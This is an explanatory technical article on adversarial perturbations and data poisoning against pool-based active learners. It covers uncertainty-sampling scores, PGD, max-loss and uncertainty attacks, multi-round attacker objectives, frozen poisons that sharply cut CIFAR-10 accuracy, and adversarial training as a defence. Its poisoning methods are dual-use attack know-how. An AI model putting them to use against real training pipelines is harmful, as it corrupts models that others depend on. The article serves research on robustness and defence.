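# Adversarial perturbations that adapt to an active learner's updates, and why static robustness tests miss them

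## Active learning and the attacker who can change the pool

Active learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program chooses the examples that people label for it. Most classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as images or documents into categories, learn from labelled examples, and labels are expensive. Settles (2010), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, cites an estimate that labelling each sound in a speech recording can take 400 times as long as the recording, or nearly seven hours for a minute of audio. Unlabelled recordings cost very little. An active learner therefore trains on a few labelled examples, selects the examples from a large unlabelled pool for which its predictions are least certain, and trains again after people label them.

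Active learning can greatly reduce the number of labels a classifier needs. In a toy problem from Settles, with 400 points from two overlapping clouds, a classifier trained on 30 randomly chosen labels got 70% of the remaining points right, and one that chose which 30 points to label got 90%. The gap after 30 labels was smaller on a real task, telling baseball posts from hockey posts in an archive of online discussions, where random choice gave 73% and active learning gave 81%.

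An attacker can exploit the same procedure because unlabelled data often come from sources nobody has checked. Anyone who can alter the data can influence which examples the learner selects for labelling. An attacker who can also track how the model changes can redo the alterations after every retraining.

### One round of learning

In the pool-based form of active learning, which Guo, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Active Learning*, describe as the most widely applied, the unlabelled examples sit together in a pool and the learner ranks them before asking about any. Training proceeds in rounds. At the start of round $t$ there is a labelled set $L_t$, a pool $U_t$, and a model whose parameters $\theta_{t-1}$ (the numbers that training adjusts) come from the previous round. An acquisition function $a$ gives each pool example a score, and the learner takes the example with the highest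 one. In the notation of *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning* (2025), slightly simplified, the choice is

$$x_t^* = \arg\max_{x \in U_t} a(x;\theta_{t-1}).$$

Learners often take a batch $B_t$ of several examples at once. The oracle, usually a human annotator, supplies the labels. The batch then leaves the pool and joins the labelled set, which *Gradient-Discrepancy Acquisition for Pool-Based Active Learning* (2026) writes as

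$$L_{t+1} = L_t \cup B_t, \qquad U_{t+1} = U_t \setminus B_t.$$

Retraining on $L_{t+1}$ gives the new parameters $\theta_t$, and the process repeats until the labelling budget runs out. In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for example, the learner labels 1% of the pool per round until it has labelled 10%.

The scores in round $t$ come from $\theta_{t-1}$, a model that exists before the round starts, so an attacker with copies of that model and the pool can work out the ranking in advance, unless the learner adds randomness. Settles notes that the pool is "usually assumed to be closed", meaning that its contents don't change during learning. The method does not strictly need this assumption, and an attacker who can change the pool can violate it.

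### How the learner ranks the pool

For each input, a classifier produces a list of probabilities, one per class. Write $p_{(1)}$ for the largest and $p_{(2)}$ for the second largest. Three common scores turn the list into a measure of uncertainty:

- Least confidence is $1 - p_{(1)}$. The learner picks the input with the highest value, the one whose favourite class has the least support.
- Margin is $p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}$. The learner picks the lowest value, where the top two classes are closest.
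- Predictive entropy is $H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, summed over all classes. The learner picks the highest value, where the probabilities are most evenly spread.

With two classes all three pick the same input, the one nearest to fifty-fifty. With three classes they can disagree. Suppose a classifier has to choose among cat, dog and fox, and the pool holds three images (entropies use natural logarithms, and bold marks each score's choice):

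| Image | Cat | Dog | Fox | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.51 | **0.01** | 0.807 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 | **0.55** | 0.05 | 1.010 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | **1.040** |

For image C the entropy is $-(0.50 \ln 0.50 + 0.25 \ln 0.25 + 0.25 \ln 0.25) = 1.040$. Margin sampling selects image A because its probabilities for cat and dog are nearly equal, but entropy ranks it last because its probability for fox is close to zero. Least confidence uses only the top probability and selects B.

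If the model gave all three classes equal probability, every score would reach its most uncertain value: 0.667 for least confidence, zero for margin and $\ln 3 \approx 1.099$ for entropy. An attacker who can alter an image to produce this tie does not need to know which of the three scores the learner uses.

These scores are old but still in use. *Active Learning Using Aggregated Acquisition Functions* (2026) describes all three alongside newer methods. One strategy in *Active In-Context Learning for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) ranks inputs by margin. Another keeps the highest-entropy inputs, then groups them by similarity to avoid filling the batch with near-duplicates.

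### Perturbations, budgets and PGD

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to change the model's answer. The alteration is called the perturbation, $\delta$, and its size is usually measured with a norm, a measure of the size of a vector. The attacker may use any $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. All the permitted versions of an input $x$ form the norm ball around $x$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the size of $\delta$ is its largest absolute entry, so with $\epsilon = 8$ on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, every pixel may change by up to 8 levels. The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length, so it allows large changes to a few pixels if the others stay the same. Both norms only roughly approximate what people notice.

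Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way of searching the ball. It looks for the point where the model's loss $J$, the number that measures how wrong its answer is, is highest. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the central attack in their work on robust training. Each step has the form

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^{k} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\, \nabla_x J(\theta, x^{k}, y)\right).$$

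For each pixel, the gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the direction that raises the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, $\alpha$ sets the step length, and the projection $\Pi$ returns any pixel that has left the ball to the ball's edge. Starting from the original image with $\epsilon = 8$ and $\alpha = 2$, a pixel whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches the edge in four steps and stays there.

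PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst point. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This is good evidence that other methods using only gradients will not do much better, though the researchers acknowledge that isolated, more damaging points may exist.

The step formula uses the model's parameters $\theta$ and the label $y$. Pool inputs have no labels yet, so an attacker who runs PGD on the pool has to guess $y$, for example by using the model's own prediction (a pseudo-label).

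### Attacking a finished model, attacking its training data

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen. An evasion attack alters the inputs to a trained model, leaving the model unchanged and putting only those inputs at risk. A poisoning attack alters what the model learns from, so errors can appear later on inputs nobody touched. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker changes training inputs but does not control their labels. This is the natural case in active learning, because the oracle looks at the altered image and labels what is in it.

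An attacker can use PGD for evasion, by perturbing test images, or for poisoning, if the perturbed images go into the pool and the learner selects them. Developers also use PGD in adversarial training, where they perturb labelled examples so that the model learns to withstand such changes. Guo and colleagues built this training into the active learning loop. Identifying the threat therefore requires knowing which data PGD changed and when.

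### Fixed, rotating and adaptive attackers

A fixed attacker computes the altered data once, before learning starts, and can do so with very little knowledge of the learner. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning* (Müller and Böttinger, 2021), the attacker knows which off-the-shelf network the learner uses to turn raw images into features, but does not know the acquisition function and has no access to the classifier on top of the network.

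A rotating attacker follows a preset schedule, such as PGD in the first round and a different method in the second, regardless of how the model changes. *Robust Active Learning (RoAL)* (Fajri, Pei and colleagues, 2024) used such a schedule in its experiment, although its formula describes an adaptive attacker. A rotating attacker may need just as much access to the model as an adaptive one, because PGD uses the gradients of whatever model it runs against. If a rotating attacker ran each method on the pool before selection, against the current model, the attack would be adaptive in everything except the choice of method.

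An adaptive attacker recomputes the attack after each round, using the current model. To do this, the attacker needs access to that model, or a good copy of it, and a way to change the pool before the learner selects again. In *Adversarial Learning* (Miller, Hu and colleagues, 2017), the attacker knows the labelled set, the pool and the classifier's current decision boundary (where its prediction changes from one class to the other), and adds one point to the pool every round. In Zhi and colleagues' work, the attacker can read the current model before selection and modify some incoming examples before they enter the pool.

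This attack is more realistic for an insider, who already has the model. As Miller and colleagues point out, an outsider would have to reconstruct the decision boundary by probing the system in the limited time between one labelling and the next, and the number of probes needed grows with the number of features.

"Adaptive attack" also has a different, established meaning in security research. Vassilev and colleagues use it for an attack whose designer knows about the defence and works around it. Such an attack can still be fixed in the sense used for active learning, if the designer computes it once and doesn't change it afterwards.

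### Where in the round the attacker can act

The order of events limits what access to the pool is worth.

| Stage of round $t$ | What happens | What someone with access only to the pool can do |
|---|---|---|
| Before selection | The model $\theta_{t-1}$ exists; the learner has not yet scored the pool | Change $U_t$. A fixed attacker's data are already there; an adaptive attacker recomputes them from $\theta_{t-1}$ |
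| Selection | The learner scores $U_t$ and takes out the batch $B_t$ | Nothing more for this round |
| Labelling | The oracle labels $B_t$, altered inputs included | Nothing to $B_t$ or its labels |
| Retraining | The learner trains on $L_{t+1}$, which gives $\theta_t$ | Nothing to $L_{t+1}$; once $\theta_t$ exists, change what remains in the pool for round $t+1$ |

An example leaves the pool once the oracle labels it. To perturb it after that, the attacker needs access to the labelled set, which is usually harder to get than access to the pool. The perturbation can still damage training and, through the retrained model, affect later selections, but it can't affect the selection of that example. The rotating schedule of Fajri and colleagues perturbs examples that already have labels.

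### Why active learning is a special case

When a model trains on everything it receives, the attacker's share of the training data is their share of the incoming data. In active learning, that share depends on how the learner ranks examples for labeling. Suppose 100 images in a pool of 10,000 are altered, and the budget is 1,000 labels. Random sampling would select about 10 altered images, or 1% of the new training data. A learner that ranks by entropy might select none of them or all 100, which would be 10%.

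Müller and Böttinger count this as an extra burden on the attacker, whose examples must be selected as well as do harm. But the attacker can also exploit the learner's tendency to select uncertain inputs by placing poisoned points on the current decision boundary, a tactic that *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) describes. *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022), which treats a corrupted pool theoretically, assumes an adversary who in effect knows the learner's queries beforehand. Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues had already warned in *Adversarial Active Learning* (2014) that assumptions peculiar to active learning add new weaknesses and amplify old ones. The learner's ranking determines which altered data enter training, so whether it helps or hinders an attacker depends largely on how well they can predict it.

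## The max-loss problem and its effect on selection

An attacker who can change the pool still has to decide how to change each input. Fajri and colleagues describe one who makes whatever change raises the current model's loss the most, within the perturbation budget. For an input $x$ with label $y$,

$$\delta = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

The solution is a max-loss perturbation. Nothing in the formula is specific to active learning, and an evasion attacker solves the same problem for a test image. The adaptive part is in the surrounding text, where the researchers write that the adversary may modify the pool "dynamically in response to the learning model's updates". Adding an index for the round puts this into the formula. Once retraining in round $t$ has produced $\theta_t$, the attacker prepares the pool for the next round by computing

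$$\delta_{t+1}(x) = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} J(\theta_t, x+\delta, y).$$

A fixed attacker with access to the starting model $\theta_0$ could solve the same problem once and keep the result unchanged. The fixed and adaptive attacks would then be identical in round 1 and differ later only in the parameters they use.

From round 2 onwards, $x$ in the formula could mean either the original input or the version the attacker has already altered. The calculations below always measure the budget from the original, so the total change never exceeds $\epsilon$. If they measured it from the altered version, the changes could add up to as much as $t\epsilon$ after $t$ rounds, and people might start to notice them.

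### Training against the attack

A learner that expects max-loss perturbations can use adversarial training, which Mądry and colleagues wrote as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the search for parameters that keep the loss low under that attack. Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald. In practice, the learner alternates between maximizing and minimizing by finding a perturbation with a high loss, replacing the original input with the perturbed one, and taking an ordinary training step.

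Fajri and colleagues adapt the idea to a learner with a small labelled set $L$ and a large pool $U$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in L}\left[J(\theta,x,y)\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x\in U}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon} J\big(\theta, x+\delta, \hat y(x+\delta)\big)\right].$$

The first term is the average loss on clean labelled data. The second is the average worst-case loss over the pool, where $\hat y$ is the model's own prediction. The weight $\gamma$ controls the trade-off between accuracy on clean data and robustness, and $\gamma = 0$ gives ordinary training. As printed, the minimum covers only the first term, but $\gamma$ can only control a trade-off if the minimum covers both. The method tested later minimises a different loss, with a penalty for changing important parameters.

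Guo and colleagues don't need a pool term because their adversarial training uses only labeled examples, whereas an attacker working on the pool doesn't know the labels.

### Running PGD without a label

Fajri and colleagues note that the attacker has to estimate $y$ from the current model. The simplest way is to record the model's top class for the unaltered input, $\hat y(x)$, and use this pseudo-label in place of $y$ at every PGD step.

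The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of length $\epsilon$ from $x$, so it needs less computation than an attack with many steps. More steps usually reach a higher loss, but in tests by Mądry and colleagues on handwritten digits and small photographs, the loss levelled off after a few steps.

A pseudo-label discards the model's uncertainty, since an input with a predicted 51% chance of being a cat is labelled a cat. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) keeps this uncertainty by using the full list of probabilities that the current model predicts as the target for each input. The method trains on labelled and unlabelled data together. The unaltered input matches its target perfectly, so the gradient there is zero, and PGD starting from $x$ would never move. The method therefore measures the gradient a tiny random step away from $x$.

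### Where the label comes from

In the procedure above, the attacker fixes the label before altering the input. The learner's objective instead uses $\hat y(x+\delta)$, the class that the model predicts for the *altered* input, and this difference produces a different attack.

The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label. Write $x'$ for the altered input $x+\delta$. If the label comes from the clean input, the loss is

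$$J = -\log p_{\hat y(x)}(x').$$

To raise the loss, which has no upper limit, the attacker makes the class the model originally predicted as improbable as possible. With two classes, this means pushing the input across the decision boundary and as far beyond it as the budget allows.

If the label comes from the altered input, it is by definition the class with the highest probability there, so

$$J = -\log p_{\hat y(x')}(x') = -\log \max_k p_k(x') = -\log p_{(1)}(x').$$

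The logarithm increases with its argument, and therefore

$$\arg\max_{x'}\left[-\log p_{(1)}(x')\right] = \arg\min_{x'}\, p_{(1)}(x') = \arg\max_{x'}\left[1 - p_{(1)}(x')\right].$$

The last expression, $1-p_{(1)}$, is the least-confidence score, so the attacker is now maximising the learner's uncertainty. That uncertainty is highest when all $K$ classes are tied, where the loss reaches its maximum of $\log K$. With two classes, pushing past the tie would lower the loss again, because the model would become confident in the other class.

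If the target were the full list of probabilities at $x'$ instead of just the top class, the loss would become predictive entropy, the score that Fajri and colleagues' learner uses to rank the pool.

In the rest of this section, the pseudo-label attack is the version that uses the clean input's label, and the uncertainty attack is the other version. In code, the two can differ only in whether the line that computes the label comes before the PGD loop or inside it.

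Researchers outside active learning also treat the two goals as distinct. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller et al., 2024) separates attacks on a model's predictions from attacks on its uncertainty. An under-confidence attack raises the uncertainty, for example to overload a hospital with patients whose data seem to call for more tests. An over-confidence attack lowers it, so that doubtful cases escape human review. In active learning, the first would use up the labelling budget and the second would keep inputs from reaching the oracle.

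*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) points out that uncertainty has no ground truth. An attacker can therefore raise or lower it without knowing the input's true class, so the uncertainty attack avoids the missing-label problem.

### Five inputs on a line

A small example shows what each attack does to the learner's ranking. Suppose a classifier sorts points on a line into plus and minus, with

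$$p(+\,|\,x) = \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The boundary is at 0, and the model is more uncertain about inputs closer to it. The pool holds five inputs, at 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1 and 2.0, and the budget is $\epsilon = 1$. Without an attack, the learner would query the input at 0.2 first.

All five pseudo-labels are plus. The loss $\ln(1+e^{-x'})$ grows as $x'$ falls, so the pseudo-label attacker moves every input one unit to the left. PGD with steps of 0.25 moves the input at 0.2 to −0.05, −0.30, −0.55 and finally −0.80, the edge of the ball.

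An uncertainty attacker's first step also leads to −0.05. The model predicts minus there, so the label flips, the gradient reverses, and the next step leads back to 0.2. The search keeps crossing the boundary, and shorter steps bring it closer to the exact maximum at 0.

| Input at | Rank before | Pseudo-label attack moves it to | Distance from boundary | New rank | Distance after uncertainty attack | New rank |
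|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 4 | 0 | tied 1st |
| 0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 3 | 0 | tied 1st |
| 0.9 | 3 | −0.1 | 0.1 | tied 1st | 0 | tied 1st |
| 1.1 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | tied 1st | 0.1 | 4 |
| 2.0 | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 5 | 1.0 | 5 |

The learner's first choice drops to fourth place under the pseudo-label attack. The attack pushes that example so far across the decision boundary that the model now predicts the opposite label with fairly high confidence.

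There is a simple rule for when this happens. The attack changes an input's distance from the boundary from $m$ to $|m-\epsilon|$, and the input becomes more uncertain only if the new distance is smaller. If $m \ge \epsilon$, it always is. If $m < \epsilon$, the new distance is $\epsilon - m$, which is smaller than $m$ only when

$$m > \frac{\epsilon}{2}.$$

The input at 0.5 is exactly at this threshold and stays as uncertain as before, while the input at 0.2 becomes less uncertain. Uncertainty increases most for inputs near $m=\epsilon$. The inputs at 0.9 and 1.1, which the learner had ranked third and fourth, are now tied for first.

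The uncertainty attack changes the distance from $m$ to $\max(m-\epsilon, 0)$. It never makes an input less uncertain or reverses the order of two inputs, but it can create ties.

A larger budget widens the gap between the attacks. With $\epsilon = 3$, the pseudo-label attack leaves distances of 2.8, 2.5, 2.1, 1.9 and 1.0. This fully reverses the ranking, so the learner starts with the input it was originally most certain about. The uncertainty attack reduces all five distances to zero, which gives the learner no basis for choosing among the inputs.

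These results assume that the attacker alters the whole pool. The best choice is different for an attacker who can alter only one input and wants the learner to select it. With $\epsilon = 1$, the pseudo-label attack raises the input at 1.1 from fourth place to first, but lowers the rank of the input at 0.2. To hide the input at 0.2 from the oracle, an attacker does best to move it away from the boundary, to 1.2, which is an over-confidence attack.

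Retraining can change the direction in which an attacker should move an input. Suppose the next model puts the boundary at 0.6, so it predicts minus for the input at 0.5. An adaptive attacker now moves the input right, to 1.5, which raises the loss on that pseudo-label from 0.64 to 1.24. A fixed attacker would still move it to −0.5, where the new model is more confident in minus and the loss falls to 0.29.

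### From the line to real networks

The rule holds exactly for any two-class linear classifier, as long as the attacker measures distance and budget with the same norm and no pixel reaches its limit of black or white. A given budget then affects all inputs equally. In a neural network, it affects some inputs much more than others, so even an uncertainty attack can reorder the pool.

Overshooting is often possible in ordinary networks. In *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2020) attacked a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network classified 95.4% of clean test images correctly, but none of them after perturbations of at most 8 brightness levels out of 255. Every image it had classified correctly was therefore within $\epsilon$ of a boundary. These figures don't measure how far past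 the boundary the perturbations pushed the images, and that distance determines whether the learner would still have selected them.

With more than two classes, a high loss no longer determines how uncertain the model is. Suppose an attack on a ten-class model lowers the pseudo-label's probability to 0.05. The loss is 3.0 however the remaining 0.95 is divided among the other classes. If one class gets all of it, the entropy is 0.20 and an entropy-based learner will probably ignore the input. If the other nine classes share it equally, the entropy is 2.29, close to the maximum of 2.30, and the learner will almost certainly request a label.

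The pseudo-label attack may not even change the prediction. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, give an example in which an attacker can reach only two outputs. With ten classes, and a small margin of 0.01, it looks like this:

| Reachable output | Pseudo-label's probability | Other probabilities | Loss | Prediction changes? | Entropy |
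|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly uniform | 0.11 | 0.09, and 0.10 for each of eight classes | 2.21 | No | 2.30 |
| Two-way contest | 0.49 | 0.51, and zero for the rest | 0.71 | Yes | 0.69 |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses the nearly uniform output, although only the output split between two classes would produce a misclassification. This choice fails as an attack on a finished model, but it is close to ideal for an attacker who wants the active learner to select the input.

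Robey and colleagues propose a different objective for attackers who do want misclassification. For each wrong class, the attacker searches for the input that most raises that class's score relative to the correct one, then keeps the best result. On the unlabeled pool, the attacker would have to use the pseudo-label in place of the correct class.

### What each label teaches the learner

The choice of label also matters for the min-max objective, where the learner trains against the attack. In the five-input example, the uncertainty attacker can bring the inputs at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 exactly to the boundary, so each contributes a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If the learner shifts the boundary from 0 to −0.1, the attacker can still bring all three inputs to it, and their losses stay at 0.69. If the inner maximum is exact, these three inputs don't help the learner choose between small shifts.

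A pseudo-label from the clean input gives the learner a clearer signal that the boundary is moving in a useful direction, because the loss of the input at 0.2 falls from 1.17 to 1.10 after the same shift.

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues trained models with this second kind of label in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019). One variant of their method first trains a classifier on the labelled examples, then uses its predictions on clean unlabelled images as fixed labels for adversarial training. Another variant uses no fixed labels and penalises changes in the predicted probabilities within the ball.

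With 4,000 labelled and 32,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, combining the variants gave a robust accuracy of 54.1%, close to the 55.5% from adversarial training with all the true labels. Purely supervised methods with only the 4,000 labels reached 32.5%. These results support adding a pool term to the loss in general, but not the particular term in Fajri and colleagues' objective, in which the label changes with the perturbation.

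Their term may also affect later selections. In practice the learner would hold each altered input fixed during a training step, and the step would make the model more confident in whatever class it predicts for that input. Miyato and colleagues used a related term, the entropy of predictions on clean inputs, and noted that minimising it exaggerates the model's predictions.

Adversarial training with true labels has the opposite effect. Ledda and colleagues prove, for an idealised two-class problem, that it leaves the model at least as uncertain on clean inputs as ordinary training would. A learner that ranks the pool by uncertainty could therefore select different examples depending on which form of robust training it uses.

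### When the pseudo-label is wrong

The pseudo-label attacker treats the model's prediction on the clean input as correct. This assumption is risky in active learning, especially for the inputs that the learner is most likely to query.

Suppose the true class of the input at 0.2 is minus. The model predicts plus, so the attacker tries to cause a mistake by pushing the input left, to −0.8. This instead corrects the model's prediction to minus, and the loss on the true label, $\ln(1+e^{x})$, falls from 0.80 to 0.37.

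This would happen often, because if the model's probabilities are accurate, an input at 0.2 has a 45% chance of being a minus. The attack raises the true loss by 0.57 if the input is a plus and lowers it by 0.43 if it is a minus, for an average increase of 0.12. An attacker who knew the label could move each input in the harmful direction and raise the loss by 0.61 on average, about five times as much.

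Tao and colleagues produced such corrections deliberately, to show how someone could make a bad model look good in a final test. They call the perturbed images hypocritical examples. One network classified 94.4% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, and all of them once perturbations steered each image towards its true class. Another, trained on 90% noisy labels, went from 9.8% on clean images to 100% on perturbed ones. Small perturbations can therefore correct nearly all of a weak model's mistakes, and an active learner's model is weakest in the early rounds.

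The comparison isn't exact, because Tao and colleagues knew the true labels, whereas a pseudo-label attacker only steers the image away from the predicted class. When the prediction is wrong, this moves the image towards the true class if there are only two classes, but with ten the image may end up in another wrong class.

Wrong pseudo-labels do much less harm when a defender uses them. Uesato and colleagues replaced half of the pseudo-labels with random wrong classes, and robust accuracy fell by less than ten percentage points. They think the unlabelled images mainly teach the model to give the same answer throughout the ball, which an image with the wrong label can still do. The defender also uses the same label to perturb the image and to train on it. In an attack on the pool, the model provides the label for the perturbation and the oracle provides the label for training, so the two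 can disagree.

### From one round to many

The max-loss formula treats the loss on every pool input as equally important, although the learner trains only on the inputs it selects. In the five-input example, the pseudo-label attack produces its highest loss, 1.17, on the input at 0.2, which it also moves from first place to fourth. If the learner requests one label per round, it will choose one of the inputs originally at 0.9 and 1.1, whose losses are only 0.74 and 0.64.

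The formula also omits the oracle's answer. The attacker maximises the loss on a guessed label, but the learner will train on whatever label the oracle gives to the altered input. The loss is computed on the current model, which the learner is about to replace, so a perturbation that does little damage now could still lead to worse selections several rounds later.

An attacker who cared about the final model would have to solve a larger problem. Suppose the learner labels $b$ inputs in each of $T$ rounds, and let $D$ be the distribution of clean test inputs. The attacker then wants

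$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_T} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[J(\theta_T, x, y)\right],$$

where in every round $t$

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\|\delta_t(x)\|_p \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in U_t,\\
&B_t = \text{the } b \text{ inputs } x \in U_t \text{ with the highest } a\big(x+\delta_t(x);\,\theta_{t-1}\big),\\
&L_{t+1} = L_t \cup \big\{\big(x+\delta_t(x),\ \text{oracle}(x+\delta_t(x))\big) : x \in B_t\big\},\\
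&U_{t+1} = U_t \setminus B_t,\\
&\theta_t = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in L_{t+1}} J(\theta, x, y).
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is the budget. The next three lines describe selection, labelling and the removal of labelled inputs from the pool, and the last is retraining. A perturbation in round 1 can change which inputs the learner selects, and therefore the model and every later selection. An attacker with a different aim, such as making the model misclassify one particular image, would change only the quantity to maximise.

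The structure comes from control theory, the study of how to steer a system that changes over time. Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control View of Adversarial Machine Learning*, describes the learner as the system, its current model as the state and the attacker's data as the input that steers it. An attack on a finished model is the one-step case, in which the model never changes. The max-loss problem has this one-step form even when the attacker solves it again every round.

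*Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) describes an attack on learners that receive examples one at a time. The attacker sees the current model and the incoming example, and alters examples to minimise an objective summed over all future steps. This objective combines the size of the alterations with the model's distance from the attacker's target. Because future examples are unknown, the attacker simulates them from past ones, plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step, then replans. There is no selection stage, so every altered example reaches the learner.

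Selection makes planning much harder. PGD works because a small change to the input usually produces a small change in the loss. Under the multi-round objective, a small change to an input often has no effect, because the learner still selects the same batch. But once the change is large enough for the input to overtake another in the ranking and alter the batch, the rest of training changes too. Trying every batch isn't possible either, since there are more than $10^{241}$ ways to choose 100 inputs from a pool of 10,000, and testing each one means retraining the model.

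Attackers therefore need a simpler goal. The max-loss formula provides one that depends only on the current model's loss, while Zhi and colleagues optimise poisoned inputs for high uncertainty so that the learner selects them.

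## What happens when perturbed examples are labelled correctly and trained on

Suppose the learner selects a slightly altered photograph of a cat, and the annotator correctly labels it a cat. Adversarial training deliberately adds the same kind of image-label pair to the training set. Such examples can help or harm the learner, depending largely on which model supplied the gradients for the perturbation, and when.

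### Regenerated or frozen

At each step of adversarial training, the developer uses the model's current parameters to find the perturbation that maximizes the loss, then trains on it for that step only. Once the model resists one perturbation, the next search finds another, so the model gradually learns to answer correctly throughout the ball of allowed perturbations.

A poisoner can solve the same problem once, using the parameters $\theta^*$ of a model that has finished training. The victim then trains a new model on the frozen results:

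$$\delta_i = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon} J(\theta^*, x_i+\delta, y_i), \qquad \theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i J(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i).$$

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* that this victim only has to fit one fixed point per image. It can fit that point and still misclassify the rest of the ball, including the original image.

*Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) uses a toy problem to show how much this matters. Each input has a label $y$ of +1 or −1, one strong feature with mean $y$, and many weak features with mean $0.01y$. Every feature has noise with a standard deviation of 1. The strong feature alone gives 84.1% accuracy. With 30,000 weak features, the best classifier, which uses all the features, reaches 97.7%.

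An attacker who may change each feature by 0.02 can move the averages of the weak features from $0.01y$ to $-0.01y$. (The exact max-loss perturbation also moves the strong feature by 0.02, with almost no effect.) A learner trained on this data associates the weak features with the opposite class, and its accuracy on clean inputs is 15.9%.

Suppose the attacker then recomputes the perturbations against the poisoned model, using the true labels and measuring the budget from the original inputs. The model's weights on the weak features have the wrong sign, so the attack reverses direction and moves the features' averages to $0.03y$. If the learner trains on equal numbers of old and new examples, the two shifts cancel on average. But the weak features now vary so much between batches that a least-squares classifier gives them a thirteenth of their usual weight.

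| Training data and method | Average of weak features, class +1 | Accuracy on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.01 | 97.7% |
| Frozen poison | −0.01 | 15.9% |
| Half frozen, half recomputed | −0.01 and 0.03 | 88.9% |
| Frozen poison, with adversarial training | −0.01 | 84.1% |

Recomputing the attack undoes most of the damage here, but only because the attacker knows the labels. The poisoned model misclassifies 84% of clean inputs, so an attacker using pseudo-labels would mislabel those inputs and push their weak features in the same direction as before. Most of the second batch would then poison the model as the first did.

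### What frozen perturbations do to a network

Fowl and colleagues tested the frozen version on CIFAR-10. They trained a network on the clean data, then used it to run 250 steps of PGD on all 50,000 training images, changing each pixel value by at most 8 brightness levels and keeping the correct labels. A new network trained on the altered images classified 6.25% of clean test images correctly, compared with 94.56% after training on clean images. Random guessing would give 10%. Training on images with random noise of the same size only reduced accuracy to 90.52%.

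The new network correctly classified 99.99% of the altered images it was trained on, but only 6.16% of the same images without the perturbations.

Fowl and colleagues' explanation is that a perturbation adds features that networks associate with another class. If the attack makes the first network classify a dog as a cat, the second network learns to associate the added cat features with the label "dog", and then classifies clean images of cats as dogs. To test this, they relabelled each altered image with the wrong class the first network had assigned it. Accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69%.

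Perturbing images towards a chosen wrong class can make a stronger poison than maximising the loss. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the max-loss attack reduced accuracy from 66.56% to 36.63%, while perturbing every image of a class towards the same wrong class reduced it to 1.45%. The researchers think the max-loss attack pushes images into too few classes, so the added features are poor predictors of the label and the network does not use them.

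The number of PGD steps also matters. On CIFAR-10, 50 steps left the victim with 16.53% accuracy, compared with 76.35% for the single-step fast gradient sign method. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) cites earlier work in which ordinary 20-step PGD examples failed to mislead networks during training. An attacker who saves compute by using fewer steps each round may therefore fool the current model but still produce a weak poison.

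In these experiments, the attacker had the true labels, a well-trained model and control of every training image, advantages that are hard to get in active learning. When the victim also had clean data, the damage almost disappeared. With half the images clean, accuracy was 92.20%, compared with 92.48% after training on the clean half alone.

### Adversarial training as a defence against the poison

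Tao and colleagues call these poisons delusive attacks and stress that they stay harmful even when experts label every example correctly. They prove that adversarial training protects against them. For any classifier $f$, let $R_{\text{nat}}$ be its average loss on a set of data as it stands and $R_{\text{adv}}$ its average loss under the worst perturbations within $\epsilon$. If $D$ is the clean data and $\hat D$ the poisoned data, with no input moved by more than $\epsilon$, then

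$$R_{\text{nat}}(f, D) \le R_{\text{adv}}(f, \hat D).$$

If the altered image is within $\epsilon$ of the original, the original is also within $\epsilon$ of the altered image. A search for the worst point within $\epsilon$ of the altered image therefore includes the original, so a model that does well at the worst point does at least as well on the original.

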